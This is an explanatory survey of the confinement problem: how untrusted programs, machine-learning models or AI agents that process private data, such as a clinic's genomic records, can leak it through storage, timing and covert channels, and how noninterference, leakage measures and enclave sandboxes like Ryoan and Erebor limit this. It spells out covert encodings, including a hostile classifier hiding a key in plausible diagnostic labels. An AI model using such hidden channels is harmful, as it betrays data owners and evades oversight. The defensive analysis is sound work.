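# Data theft by untrusted programs and models in shared computing, and limits on what they can communicate

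## Private data processed by a program the owner does not trust

People and organisations often process private data with software that someone else wrote, on computers that someone else runs. A taxpayer uploads income documents to a tax-preparation site. A patient sends a sample to a genetics company, which may rent its machines and some of its software from a larger firm. Any of these parties could copy the data, and the software adds another risk, because a program that can read a record can also try to send it elsewhere. Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have studied how to let a program use data without passing it on, which they call confinement.

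### The three parties

Suppose a clinic has its patients' genomic records and wants to know which patients carry variants linked to disease. The clinic has no software for this, so it sends the records to an analysis program that a biotechnology company wrote. The program runs on a server that the company rents from a cloud provider.

The clinic is the data owner, and it wants to keep its private data secret. The biotechnology company is the code provider. The host is the cloud provider, together with its machine, administrators and system software. The worker is the running program that reads the records. In other settings, the worker could be a machine-learning model or an AI agent. A channel is anything that the worker can influence and an outsider can observe.

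The clinic has reason to distrust both the biotechnology company and the cloud provider. The company may have written its program to copy genomes as well as analyse them. The threat at the cloud provider could come from the firm itself, a curious administrator, an intruder who has taken over the operating system, or another customer whose virtual machine runs on the same hardware. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), a system for running untrusted programs on secret data, treats all of these as possible attackers. It also covers cases where the code provider and the host collude or are the same company. Collusion matters because a leak needs a sender and a receiver. The code provider decides what the program does, and the host sees most of what the program does to the machine, so one can send the data and the other can receive it.

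The biotechnology company may also have reason to distrust others. The clinic might try to copy the company's proprietary analysis program. And if the company passes part of the work to someone else's machine-learning service, it may have to disclose its own findings about which genes are associated with which diseases, which would give it the same problem as the clinic. This section is about the clinic's records, but the same reasoning applies each time data is passed to another party.

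Ordinary security tools offer limited protection against an untrusted program. Access control determines which programs may open a file, but Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that it does not control what a program does with the contents afterwards. Encryption protects the records on their way to the server, but the worker needs them in readable form. Firewalls in practice let some traffic through, and cannot determine whether that traffic reveals a patient's genome. Antivirus software looks for patterns from known attacks, so it offers little protection against new code written to leak the data.

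### How a worker can get data out

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), a three-page paper, is the classic statement of the problem. Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, considered a "customer" who calls a "service" on a shared computer and has already prevented the service from touching any data except its input. The service can still harm the customer by doing its job badly or by sending the input to its author. If it does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence and can demand compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

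Lampson wanted a guarantee that would hold for any program. A confined program must be unable to leak data, but it need not work properly, and the system may well trap it if it tries to escape. He listed seven leaks to show how much this requires, and the table restates them in terms of the worker and its code provider.

| What the worker does | How the code provider collects the data | Lampson's category |
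|---|---|---|
| Remembers the data after the run | Calls the program later and asks for it | Storage |
| Writes a permanent file in the provider's directory | Reads the file at leisure | Storage |
| Creates a temporary file and grants the provider access | Checks for the file at intervals and reads it before the run ends | Storage |
| Sends a message through the operating system | Receives it in another process | Storage |
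| Encodes data in the bill for the service | Reads its own copy of the bill | Legitimate |
| Opens and closes files that the provider can write | Tests whether each file is in use | Storage |
| Varies its load on the machine | Watches how fast the machine responds | Covert |

The worker can leak data through open files without writing anything. Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, so a file in use can represent a 1 and a free file a 0. Lampson's scheme uses three files. The worker sets the first to the bit it wants to send, then sets the second to signal that the bit is ready. The receiving program detects the signal, reads the bit, and sets the third file to acknowledge it. Both programs then clear their signals and repeat the process for the next bit. The worker needs only permission to read some files that its author can write, which looks harmless.

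In the last leak in the table, a worker alternates between heavy computation and heavy disk use, or varies how often it fetches memory pages from disk, and a program running at the same time detects the resulting changes in the machine's speed. Other users' activity makes this signal noisy. Lampson observed that the noise does not prevent the leak, because codes from information theory can get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the worker has some effect on the machine, however small.

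Lampson sorts the examples into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use something the operating system keeps and another program can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information out, and the worker slips extra information into them. Covert channels, such as system load, were never intended to carry information at all. Later usage is wider, and Sabelfeld and Myers apply the term to any mechanism whose main purpose isn't communication, including the trick with open files. From here on, "covert channel" has that wider sense and implies that the worker uses the channel deliberately.

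Lampson then looked for rules that would stop all of this. A confined program must keep no memory between calls. If it also calls no other program, it cannot leak, but this second condition is unworkable in practice because even reading input or sharing the processor involves the operating system. Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if each is either confined as well or trusted by the customer. The operating system has to be among the trusted ones.

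This makes the operating system solely responsible for blocking every channel it offers. Storage channels are easier to block. If somebody tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the system can give the confined program its own copy, and the writer learns nothing. Lampson proposed "masking" for bills and system load, which means that the customer, rather than the worker, determines everything that goes into the channel. He defended letting the customer set the bill by pointing to industrial purchasing, where the buyer computes the price from the seller's published terms and sends an order, which the seller may refuse. To mask load, the operating system would have to make the worker's behaviour match what the customer specified, by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses.

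Lampson acknowledged two remaining weaknesses. The operating system can block only the channels its designers have thought of, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Enforcement may also be expensive, so a customer who can accept some leakage could settle for a limit on the covert channels' capacity, the number of bits they can carry.

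In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Lipner argued that an operating system can control storage channels by enforcing a formal policy on where a borrowed program may write. Timing channels are harder to close because the program and its author can both perceive time. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe a timing channel as one that carries information by when something happens rather than by what happens. One remedy is to give every program a virtual clock that advances only with the program's own activity, so that it cannot detect the load that others create. However, people outside the system can still time the program with their own clocks. If the biotechnology company can see that one patient's analysis took ten minutes and another's took eleven, no adjustment to the clock inside the server will hide the difference. Lipner thought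 the storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the timing channels would cause an unreasonable loss.

Experience with Multics, a time-sharing system of the same era, supports that judgement. A recollection on Multicians, a website about the system's history, describes how a colleague demonstrated a channel that used page faults, the delays that occur when a program needs memory that is currently on disk. The writer realized that any resource programs share dynamically is a channel, because whether one program has to wait can depend on what another has done. Closing the page-fault channel would have required extra bookkeeping and disk reads. Closing the similar channel through the processor would have required the scheduler to allot time in advance, whether or not anyone needed it. Much of the economy of a shared machine, such as a rented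 server, comes from avoiding that kind of waste.

### A test for whether anything leaks

Lampson's rules are instructions for a system builder and provide no definition against which someone could check a finished system. Goguen and Meseguer supplied such a definition, called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

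They made this exact by treating the computer as an abstract machine. Users issue commands, each command may change the machine's state, and each user sees some output that depends on the state. Let w be any sequence of commands from any users, and let view(u, w) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Let purge(G, w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group H if, for every sequence w and every user u in H,

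view(u, w) = view(u, purge(G, w)).

In the example, G is the clinic and H is the biotechnology company. The condition holds if the company sees exactly what it would have seen had the clinic never submitted a record. This standard is strict. Goguen and Meseguer give the case of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating and changing that file do not interfere with some user, the system must keep reporting to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done with it since.

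For a single program, the test simplifies to running it twice with inputs that differ only in the secret part. The program fails if an outsider can ever tell the two runs apart. The program below has one secret, *carrier*, which is 1 if the patient carries a certain variant and 0 otherwise. It also has one variable, *public*, which outsiders can read at the end.

```
public := 0
if carrier = 1 then public := 1
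```

The program fails because *public* always ends up equal to *carrier*, even though no line copies the secret into the public variable. The information travels through the choice of branch, which Sabelfeld and Myers call an implicit flow. Such flows are hard to catch with a monitor that watches a program as it runs. A monitor could flag the second line when it changes a public variable because of a secret one. But for a patient without the variant, the second line changes nothing, so the monitor has nothing to flag, and an outsider can still infer from the final 0 that the patient is not a carrier. The monitor misses this leak because it observes only one run, while whether a program keeps a secret depends on all the runs it could make.

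*A Semantic Approach to Secure Information Flow* (Leino and Joshi, 1997) uses further small programs to test the definition. A program that copies the secret into the public variable and then overwrites that variable with 6 is secure, although its first step alone would not be. A program that publishes the square of a secret number is insecure even though it hides the number's sign, because a partial leak still counts. A program that runs forever when the secret is 0, and stops otherwise, is insecure if anyone can notice that it has not stopped.

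That last case shows that the verdict depends on what the outsider can observe. Suppose the clinic's program always ends with *public* at 0, but waits for a minute first if the patient is a carrier. The final value reveals nothing, but anyone who times the program can tell whether the patient is a carrier. Leino and Joshi's definition can cover this leak if the analyst adds running time to the list of public variables, but it doesn't specify that running time should be included. A proof of noninterference covers only the observations in the model, so an attacker may still learn private data by observing something else.

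### Who receives the output

The test is even more restrictive for programs that must report a result. Suppose the clinic lets the worker send a research institute the share of its patients who carry a variant. If one patient's record is changed from carrier to non-carrier, the share changes, so the two runs differ and the program fails. Even an honest program fails, because the number the institute wants depends on the records. *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, gives everyday examples of programs that noninterference rejects. A password check reveals at least that a wrong guess is wrong, and a program that publishes the average salary reveals something about the salaries.

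Their alternative is to name the formula whose value the program may release, and to require that it release nothing else. If two sets of secret inputs give the same value for that formula, outsiders must see the same behaviour. The salary case shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose two employees earn 2 and 3. Their average is 2.5, even if they swap salaries. A dishonest program can overwrite both entries with the first employee's salary and then publish "the average", which is now that employee's salary, 2 before the swap and 3 after it. They call this laundering. Another of their examples is an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it holds enough money for a purchase. A program that repeats the question with suitably chosen prices can learn the entire balance one bit at a time.

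Sabelfeld and Myers's method can rule out such programs automatically by checking the program text and rejecting any change to a secret before its permitted release. The clinic would need the biotechnology company's source code, written in a language built for such checks, and a company that regards its program as a trade secret has reason to refuse. The method also takes the permitted formula as given, so whoever writes the policy must decide whether an average over two people is safe to publish.

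Another approach is to route every release through a component that everybody trusts. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) gives the mathematics for policies of this type, where information may pass from a secret level to a lower one only through a "downgrader". Such a policy determines where releases happen, but deciding what the trusted component should let through is a separate problem, as Rushby notes in a similar case. Goguen and Meseguer had likewise left out of their theory whatever people can infer, by logic or statistics, from information they are authorised to have.

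It therefore matters who gets the result. If the report goes back to the clinic alone, it can contain anything from the records, since they were the clinic's already. Noninterference then has to hold only towards the company, the host and the rest of the world, and a useful program can meet that requirement. Trusted software around the worker can encrypt the report so that only the clinic can read it. A hostile worker then needs some other channel, such as the length of the report, when it appears, or the load on the server. Some of these channels have direct remedies. For example, Hunt and colleagues make the size of the output a fixed function of the size of the input, so that the length reveals nothing about the contents.

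If the report goes to anyone else, the worker can leak private data through it. A worker that may send the research institute a percentage to eight decimal places can put the true figure in the first three places and part of a patient's genome in the rest. Isolating the worker can't prevent this, because the system has to deliver the output. The remaining options are to restrict the output, inspect it, or add noise to it.

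The clinic would have to decide this for each output, and again whenever a recipient changes. Even when the medical report goes only to the clinic, the bill still goes to the biotechnology company. If the clinic later forwards the report to an insurer or quotes it in a publication, people outside the clinic see words and numbers that the worker chose.

### A hostile program on a hostile machine

Lampson could assume that the customer trusted the operating system, but the clinic cannot trust it because it belongs to the host. Defences against an untrusted host exist, but they solve a different problem from Lampson's.

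Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, which shields part of the memory from the rest of the machine. In Intel's version, SGX, a program can run inside a protected region called an enclave. The processor keeps readable data on the chip and encrypts it whenever it moves to main memory, so an administrator who inspects that memory finds only ciphertext. This keeps the host from reading the records, but the untrusted program inside the enclave can still read them. Hunt and colleagues stress that enclaves exist to protect an application that the user trusts. A hostile application can signal to the host through its ordinary requests to the operating system. For example, it can request data in one large piece to send a 1 and in two small pieces to send a 0, and the host can read each bit by counting the requests.

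A sandbox, which is trusted software that restricts what a worker can reach and send, can intercept those requests and refuse them. But it cannot protect itself or the records from a hostile operator of the machine it runs on. The operator can read the records out of memory or replace the sandbox with a version that lets everything through, and the clinic cannot detect either remotely.

Ryoan confines the worker in a sandbox and runs both inside an enclave, which the hardware protects from the host. Before sending anything, the clinic asks the processor for a signed statement of which software it has loaded, a step known as remote attestation. The clinic still has to trust the sandbox and Intel's hardware, but it no longer has to trust the biotechnology company or the cloud provider.

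The Ryoan paper lists several leaks that even this combination does not prevent. A hostile operating system can still see which pages of memory an enclave uses, and other researchers had already used this to reconstruct words and images from the documents inside. Programs on the same processor core can learn about each other from the speed of the cache, the processor's small store of recently used data. Someone with access to the hardware can watch the addresses that pass between processor and memory. The worker can also leak data through how long it runs, though Ryoan limits it to doing so once per request.

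Each of these effects can leak data through a side channel or a covert channel. An honest program whose memory accesses happen to depend on a patient's genome leaks through a side channel. A hostile program that deliberately encodes the genome in its memory accesses uses a covert channel. The physical effect may be identical, but the covert channel is harder to defend against. An honest program's author is on the clinic's side and can rewrite the code to remove the pattern, whereas a hostile author picks whichever pattern the receiver can read most easily and repeats it as often as necessary. Hunt and colleagues cite an experiment in which one virtual machine extracted encryption keys from another that was not cooperating, and they note that the problem gets worse when the two sides collude. A defence that only adds noise may be enough to protect an honest program from an eavesdropper, but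 by Lampson's argument about codes, it mostly just slows the leak from a hostile one.

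## How many bits a worker can leak

The clinic needs a way to measure leaks before it can set the kind of limit that Lampson allowed for. The simplest way is to count the different things an outsider might observe.

### Counting the possible observations

Suppose the worker is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same behaviour, and an outsider watching one run can see any of N distinguishable results. A result is everything the outsider observes, including the output, its length and the finishing time. Each possible secret leads to exactly one result, so the worker sorts the possible secrets into N groups, and the outsider learns only which group the secret belongs to. It takes log2 N binary digits to number N groups, so the run reveals at most log2 N bits.

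Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), connected this count to the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. If there are M equally likely secrets, a guess made before the run succeeds with probability 1/M. After the run, the attacker knows which group contains the secret and guesses any member of it. The secret falls in a group of m members with probability m/M, and the guess is then right with probability 1/m, so each group adds 1/M to the overall chance of success. With N groups, the chance is N/M, which is N times the chance before the run.

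Smith calls the probability of the attacker's best guess the vulnerability, V. The min-entropy leakage is the increase in V, expressed in bits:

leakage = log2 ( V after the run / V before the run ).

If all secrets are equally likely, a deterministic worker with N possible results leaks exactly log2 N bits. In other cases, including when the worker makes random choices, a single run can leak at most log2 N bits. This is because the vulnerability after the run is a sum with one term for each result, and no term can exceed the vulnerability before the run.

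Earlier researchers had mostly measured leaks with Shannon entropy, which averages the attacker's uncertainty over all cases. Smith showed that this average can rank the more dangerous of two programs as the one that leaks less. In Smith's example, both programs handle a random 128-bit key. The first publishes the whole key if the key's last three bits are zero, and otherwise publishes the number 1. The second always publishes the last 17 bits. By the Shannon measure, the first leaks about 16.2 bits and the second 17. But the first gives away the key one time in eight, while the second leaves the attacker a one in 2^111 chance of guessing the rest. Min-entropy leakage ranks them correctly, at about 125 bits for the first and 17 for the second.

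This measure is still a single number, and Smith acknowledges that it misses some differences between programs. A program that always reveals all but three bits of the key also scores 125. That program is worse than the all-or-nothing one if the attacker may guess several times, and arguably better if one wrong guess sets off an alarm. A later result, nicknamed the "miracle" theorem in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), addresses part of this problem. The analyst describes what the attacker wants with a gain function, which can reward a near miss or allow several guesses. Whatever the gain function, a program with N possible results can multiply the attacker's expected gain by at most N. The same limit applies to facts that are only correlated with the data, such as a sister's risk of an inherited disease.

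### Several channels and several runs

If an outsider can see one of N1 possible outputs and one of N2 possible finishing times, there are at most N1 × N2 combinations, which can reveal at most log2(N1 × N2) = log2 N1 + log2 N2 bits. By the same argument, k runs with N possible results each reveal at most k × log2 N bits.

These sums are upper limits, because two channels may reveal the same thing. For the same reason, *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives an upper bound but no lower bound on min-entropy leakage for channels that share a secret. Smith gives an example in which the actual leakage can be far below the sum. A password check and a comparison ("is the secret larger than this?") both have two possible answers, so each leaks at most one bit. Ten password guesses can produce only 11 different histories, because guessing stops after a correct guess.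 Ten well-chosen comparisons can produce 1,024. An honest program might leak as little as the password check, but the clinic has to assume that a hostile one leaks as much as the comparison.

### A classifier that leaks a key

Suppose the biotechnology company's worker is a classifier that reads a patient's file and returns one of 1,000 diagnostic labels, which the company can see. The files also contain a 128-bit encryption key. One label carries just under 10 bits (log2 1,000).

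The company numbers the labels from 000 to 999 in advance. A 128-bit key written in decimal has up to 39 digits. The worker divides these into 13 groups of three, and in each run it returns the label whose number matches one group. After 13 runs the company has the key. Twelve runs would not be enough, since they allow only 10^36 combinations and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys.

If the company can also see when each run ends, and the system rounds finishing times to eight permitted values, the timing adds to the leak. Eight possible finishing times carry three bits, as Hunt and colleagues note. Each run then has 8,000 possible results and can leak just under 13 bits, so the company needs only 10 runs.

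Most of the labels would be wrong, and the clinic might notice. A more careful worker could avoid this by leaking more slowly. If the 1,000 labels form 500 pairs of near-synonyms, the worker can pick the pair that matches its honest diagnosis, then send one bit by choosing which of the two labels to output. Leaking the key then takes 128 runs, and every diagnosis looks reasonable.

A worker with a larger output can leak a whole key in one run. If it returns a report of exactly 1,024 bytes, the fixed size prevents it from leaking data through the report's length, but the content can still carry up to 8,192 bits, enough for 64 keys of 128 bits each. The weights of a trained model can hold far more, if they leave the machine.

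### Randomness and repeated input

The 13-run attack works only if the worker can determine which group of digits to send next. A date or serial number in the file is enough. Without one, if the worker is deterministic and has no memory between runs, sending it the same file 13 times produces the same label each time and reveals no more than one run would.

This protection fails if the worker can make random choices. Hunt and colleagues describe a worker that picks one bit of the input at random and leaks it. If the user keeps submitting the same data, the worker can eventually reveal all of it. The receiver needs to know each bit's position as well as its value, which for a 128-bit key takes 256 of the 1,000 available labels. Some positions come up repeatedly before others appear at all, so collecting the whole key takes about 700 runs on average. Sending five bits at a time uses 832 labels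 and reduces the average to about 100 runs.

The attack is much weaker when the outsider can see very little. If identical runs differ only in the worker's random choices, their order carries no information, so the receiver can use only how often each result occurred. With two possible finishing times, 1,000 runs give 1,001 possible counts, which is under 10 bits in total. With eight finishing times, leaking a 128-bit key would take at least a million runs. A serial number in the file would remove this limit, because the worker could use it as a counter.

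Ryoan therefore lets the user deny the worker access to randomness. It also gives each worker one chance to process an input and resets its secure connections whenever one breaks, so that the host can't replay old data to get another run. The clinic can still submit the same file again later.

Randomness helps the data owner when trusted code controls it. For example, blinding randomises the input to a cryptographic operation so that the operation's running time reveals less about the key. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) proves limits on how many bits of min-entropy an attacker can extract from such a system.

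### Official limits on leakage rates

The US Department of Defense (1985) put numbers on tolerable leakage in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard, since retired, for computers that hold classified information. It counts bits per second rather than bits per run:

- Above 100 bits per second, a covert channel is "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and the Department thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device prints.
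- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 0.1 bits per second, the system should be able to record the channel's use wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and respond.

The middle threshold comes from the difficulty of closing channels. Slow channels are often built deep into a system's design, and slowing them further tends to slow legitimate users too. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, worked out this trade-off for a database with 15 participants that accepts an update only if all of them vote for it. A hostile participant can signal a 1 by voting no. The system can obscure the signal by making participants vote no at random, but honest updates then fail too. By their formula, if each participant randomly votes no 10% of the time, an update takes nearly five attempts on average, and at 30% it takes about 210.

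Gligor (1993) wrote in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, the government's companion guide to the standard, that the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second are "not justified based on any specific policy". The guide also identifies weaknesses in the recording requirement. A system must be able to record the use of covert channels, but nobody has to switch the recording on. Even a complete record may not show what the sender took, because the sender can encrypt the data first. The standard also has no rule for channels used together. Ten channels at 0.09 bits per second each fall below the recording threshold, but together they carry 0.9 bits per second.

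Gligor's figures for Secure Xenix, a hardened operating system, show what the limits allow in practice. In one channel, the sender fills or frees the last place in a table of files, and the receiver tests whether it can open another file. On an IBM personal computer of the period, this could carry 47.6 bits per second. In a slower channel, the sender puts a file into a directory or removes it, and the receiver tries to delete the directory, which works only if it is empty. This carries about 0.5 bits per second, which is within the "acceptable" range but would still deliver a 128-bit key in just over four minutes.

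### Small secrets and slow channels

Gligor argues that the acceptable leak rate depends on what the system holds, and gives two examples. The first system holds 10,000 satellite images, about 21 billion bits in total. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" mark, would take over three minutes to leak one image and an hour to leak 18, less than 0.2% of the set. Gligor considers that threat negligible, partly because such a long transmission would probably show up in the logs. The second system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, which is too slow to leak a whole key before the session ends.

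The clinic has both kinds of secret. The table shows how long each would take to leak at the three official rates. The times are based on a genome of three billion letters at two bits each, and a password of eight characters chosen at random from the 94 printable keyboard characters.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 0.1 bits/s | At 1 bit/s | At 100 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient carries a variant | 1 | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
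| One diagnosis out of 1,000 | 10 | 100 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Random eight-character password | 53 | 9 minutes | 53 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Encryption key | 128 | 21 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
| One uncompressed genome | 6 billion | 1,900 years | 190 years | 2 years |

A limit of 1 bit per second protects the genome as a whole, but the worker has read the file and can choose which part to send. An attacker also doesn't always need the whole secret. If a patient's password is one of a million common ones, 10 leaked bits reduce the list to about 1,000, which the attacker can try one by one.

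Moskowitz and Kang object to relying on capacity for short secrets, because capacity is a long-run average and a channel with zero capacity can still leak. In their example, the first bit takes one clock tick to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate falls towards zero, yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. They propose a "small message criterion", which specifies how long a message the owner will tolerate leaking, in how much time and with what accuracy.

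A count of bits can understate the harm to an individual. Suppose 1 patient in 100 carries the variant and the worker reveals each patient's status exactly. An attacker who always guesses "not a carrier" is right 99% of the time before the leak, and 100% of the time after it. By Smith's formula, the leak is only about 0.015 bits per patient, even though it identifies every carrier.

For a large dataset, the clinic can reasonably set a budget for leaked bits and divide it by the number each run can leak to get a maximum number of runs. For a key or password, the budget must cover every run and every channel for as long as the secret is in use. No useful budget exists for a yes-or-no diagnosis, because one clear bit reveals it. In that case, the system must either meet the noninterference test or add enough noise to hide any one patient's effect on the result, as differential privacy does.

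## Sandboxes that cut a worker off once it has seen the data

Ryoan tries to come close to noninterference towards the host and the biotechnology company by restricting the worker once the file arrives. Before then, the worker can use storage and the network much as any program does. Afterwards, it can only compute and produce one output, and Ryoan then erases any information from the file that the worker still holds.

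### One request through Ryoan

Ryoan first checks the company's program using Native Client, a Google sandbox that confines programs by restricting their machine code. Ryoan needs this because the sandbox and the worker share one enclave, so the processor does not separate them. A validator disassembles the program and accepts it only if every instruction follows a strict format. The format confines memory accesses to the worker's own region and limits where the program can jump, so it cannot skip the safeguards. Ryoan also refuses programs that contain SGX instructions or generate new code as they run.

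The worker then sets itself up. It can read files, download data and load a model, because it has not yet seen anyone else's secrets. Existing programs need few changes because of this freedom. The worker must settle in advance how much memory it may use and which files it will need later. When it is ready, it calls a Ryoan function and waits for work.

Letting a worker communicate freely during set-up creates a risk even if the host denies the worker randomness. The worker could download a different number each time the host starts it and use that number to choose which part of a file to leak through any remaining channel. If the clinic submitted the same file after each restart, the company could collect a new piece each time.

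After checking by remote attestation that the genuine sandbox is running, the clinic sends the file over an encrypted connection. Ryoan reads the entire file into memory before giving the worker any of it, so the worker cannot signal through the size of its requests. From this point the worker cannot make system calls, which programs use to get files, memory or network connections from the operating system. Ryoan handles the essential ones itself, inside the enclave. It allocates memory from a fixed-size pool and provides an in-memory file system with the usual commands for opening, reading and writing files.

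ClamAV, a popular virus scanner, can work under these rules. It loads its database of virus signatures during set-up. When it later takes apart a PDF attachment, it saves the pieces as temporary files that never leave the enclave.

The worker cannot read from disk, even if the files there are encrypted. The operating system would see which files the worker opened and which parts it read, and a hostile worker could encode a patient's genome in those choices. For the same reason, Ryoan never moves part of the worker's memory to disk when space runs short. A technique called oblivious RAM can hide the pattern of reads, but Hunt and colleagues judged its overhead too high.

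When the worker finishes, Ryoan pads or cuts the output to a length calculated by a formula from the input's length. The formula is part of the job's description, which the clinic approves before it sends any data. For a spam filter, the formula could be the length of the email plus a few bytes for the spam score. The clinic can also hide the input's length by padding the file before sending it.

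Finally, Ryoan returns the worker to the state it was in just before the file arrived. Restarting the program would have the same effect, but set-up often takes far longer than the work itself. For example, ClamAV takes about 24 seconds to load its signatures, while the whole service handles an email in about an eighth of a second. Ryoan therefore copies the worker's writable memory once, after set-up. It tracks which pages of memory the worker changes during each request and afterwards restores only those, which takes less than 10 milliseconds. The host has to help with the tracking, which reveals to it which pages change. Restoring all of the writable memory every time would avoid this leak but take longer.

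A data owner can save time by letting a worker handle several inputs between resets. Hunt and colleagues warn that a worker filtering a batch of emails could find a password in one of them and leak it gradually by varying how long it spends on the others.

Ordinary software often leaves private data behind. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports searches of a computer's memory after a language model had answered. In one test, the researchers recovered prompts from 11 of 12 earlier users. Moving part of the model's work to a graphics processor did not solve the problem, because the software still handles the prompt in main memory first.

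### Chains of workers and their labels

A job can involve workers from several companies. Suppose the biotechnology company extracts the relevant features from a patient's file, passes them to a cloud firm's classifier, and turns the classifier's predictions into a report. Both the clinic's records and the biotechnology company's choice of features have to stay secret.

Ryoan uses secrecy labels to decide when to cut a worker off. A label is a set of tags, each naming a party whose secrets the data may contain. A worker that reads labelled data takes on the label, and Ryoan attaches the same label to everything the worker writes. A worker can add or remove its own company's tag but no other party's. While its label contains no other party's tag, the worker can use the network and storage, since Ryoan assumes that each company trusts its own code with its own secrets. Once the label includes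 another party's tag, the worker can no longer make system calls or store anything permanently.

In the example, the patient's file arrives with the clinic's tag. The biotechnology company's first worker extracts features from the file and adds the company's tag to them. The classifier reads these features, so its predictions carry both tags, and it cannot remove either one. The company's second worker then checks that the predictions do not reveal which features were chosen, and removes the company's tag. Only the sandbox can remove the clinic's tag, which it does when it delivers the report to the clinic.

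The clinic writes or approves the plan that sets which worker passes data to which. Ryoan gives a worker only one chance to process each input. It enforces this rule with the reset and by forbidding loops in the plan, since a loop would let a worker process the same data twice.

Ryoan also keeps the traffic between workers in a fixed pattern, because the host can watch it. Each worker waits for complete input from all the workers before it in the plan, then sends its padded output to all the workers after it. For example, an image service could not save effort by sending only outdoor pictures to its horse detector, because the host would see which pictures went there.

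The clinic can ask for a record of which workers handled each file. This helps if a version of a program later turns out to be faulty, but Ryoan does not check that a worker does its job properly.

### What Ryoan costs

Hunt and colleagues tested four services on a laptop with an early SGX processor. Ryoan needs features from the second version of SGX, which was not yet available, so they estimated part of the overhead by adding delays.

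| Service | Test input | Slowdown compared with ordinary Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 12 images | 27% |
| Spam and virus filtering | 250 emails, 30% with attachments | 48% |
| Translation | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |
| Disease prediction | 20,000 small health records | 419% |

Ryoan slows a program much more when each input needs little work, because it has to buffer, pad and reset for every input. Resetting added 55% to the running time of the disease predictions, which take about a millisecond each, and 3% to that of the image service, which takes about two seconds per image.

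A 419% slowdown adds a few milliseconds to a clinic's report on one patient, but a company that answers millions of such requests would need about five times as much computing power.

### The same rules in a confidential virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine shields a whole operating system and its programs from the host. The company offering a service in such a machine usually controls all the software in it, so either the program or the operating system could copy the clinic's data. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) adapts the sandbox to this setting.

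The kernel, the core of the operating system, normally controls everything inside the virtual machine. Erebor puts a small trusted monitor above it. Both run at the same hardware privilege level, so Erebor has to separate them itself. It alters the kernel so that a few sensitive operations become requests to the monitor. These include changing the tables that determine which program can reach which memory, choosing what happens at an interrupt, and calling the host.

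The virtual machine loads the monitor first. The monitor scans the kernel's code for any byte sequence that would perform a sensitive operation, and starts the kernel only if it finds none. After that, it stops the kernel from accessing the monitor's memory or making unchecked changes to kernel code. The kernel still handles most of the tasks involved in running the machine, so the monitor has less than 5,000 lines of code.

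Each client gets a separate sandbox with two kinds of memory. Private memory holds the client's data and everything the worker writes, and the monitor keeps the kernel, other programs and devices out of it. Shared memory holds material that many clients need, such as a language model or a drug database. The worker can write to shared memory during set-up, but the monitor makes that memory read-only once the client's data arrives, so the worker cannot leave a message there for another program. Sharing also saves space, since eight sandboxes using a 4 GB language model needed about 8 GB with one shared copy and would need about 36 GB with separate copies.

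Once the data arrives, the monitor kills any worker that makes a system call or tries to call the host. A library inside the sandbox provides files, memory and threads, so a worker that isn't trying to leak data rarely needs either kind of call. Erebor makes two exceptions. The worker can request that the monitor fetch the client's data or return a result, and it can look up the processor's features, which the monitor supplies from a stored copy. Erebor must also allow hardware interrupts, because the kernel uses them to switch between programs. When one occurs, the monitor saves and hides the values the worker is using before the kernel takes over.

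Killing the worker still leaves a channel open. A hostile worker could make a forbidden call for some patients and not others, and the kernel would detect which sandboxes were killed. The clinic would at least notice the missing results.

Erebor's monitor encrypts each result and pads it to a fixed length. It wipes the sandbox's private memory when the client's session ends, whereas Ryoan resets after every input. A worker under Erebor can therefore carry information between requests in the same session.

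Zhang and colleagues measured slowdowns of 4.5% to 13.2% on five services, averaging 8.1%. The services were image segmentation, drug database search, social network analysis, intrusion detection, and a seven-billion-parameter language model, Llama 2, that translated text and generated code. The language model slowed the most. Set-up took 11.5% to 52.7% longer than in an ordinary confidential virtual machine, but a service can complete it before clients arrive.

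Erebor improves on Ryoan partly because it leaves the worker's own instructions unchanged. It keeps programs apart using the processor's memory tables, whereas Ryoan uses Native Client, which restricts the worker's machine code throughout. The comparison is approximate because the services and hardware differ and Erebor resets less often. Erebor's prototype also passed client data through a local debugging interface, so its figures exclude the overhead of the network connection.

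Erebor does not cover graphics processors or other accelerators, and it assumes that one company supplies the whole service. It also does not cover leaks through timing or through shared parts of the processor such as caches. The untrusted kernel is in a good position to observe these leaks because it runs on the same processor as the worker.

### Shared enclaves and secret code

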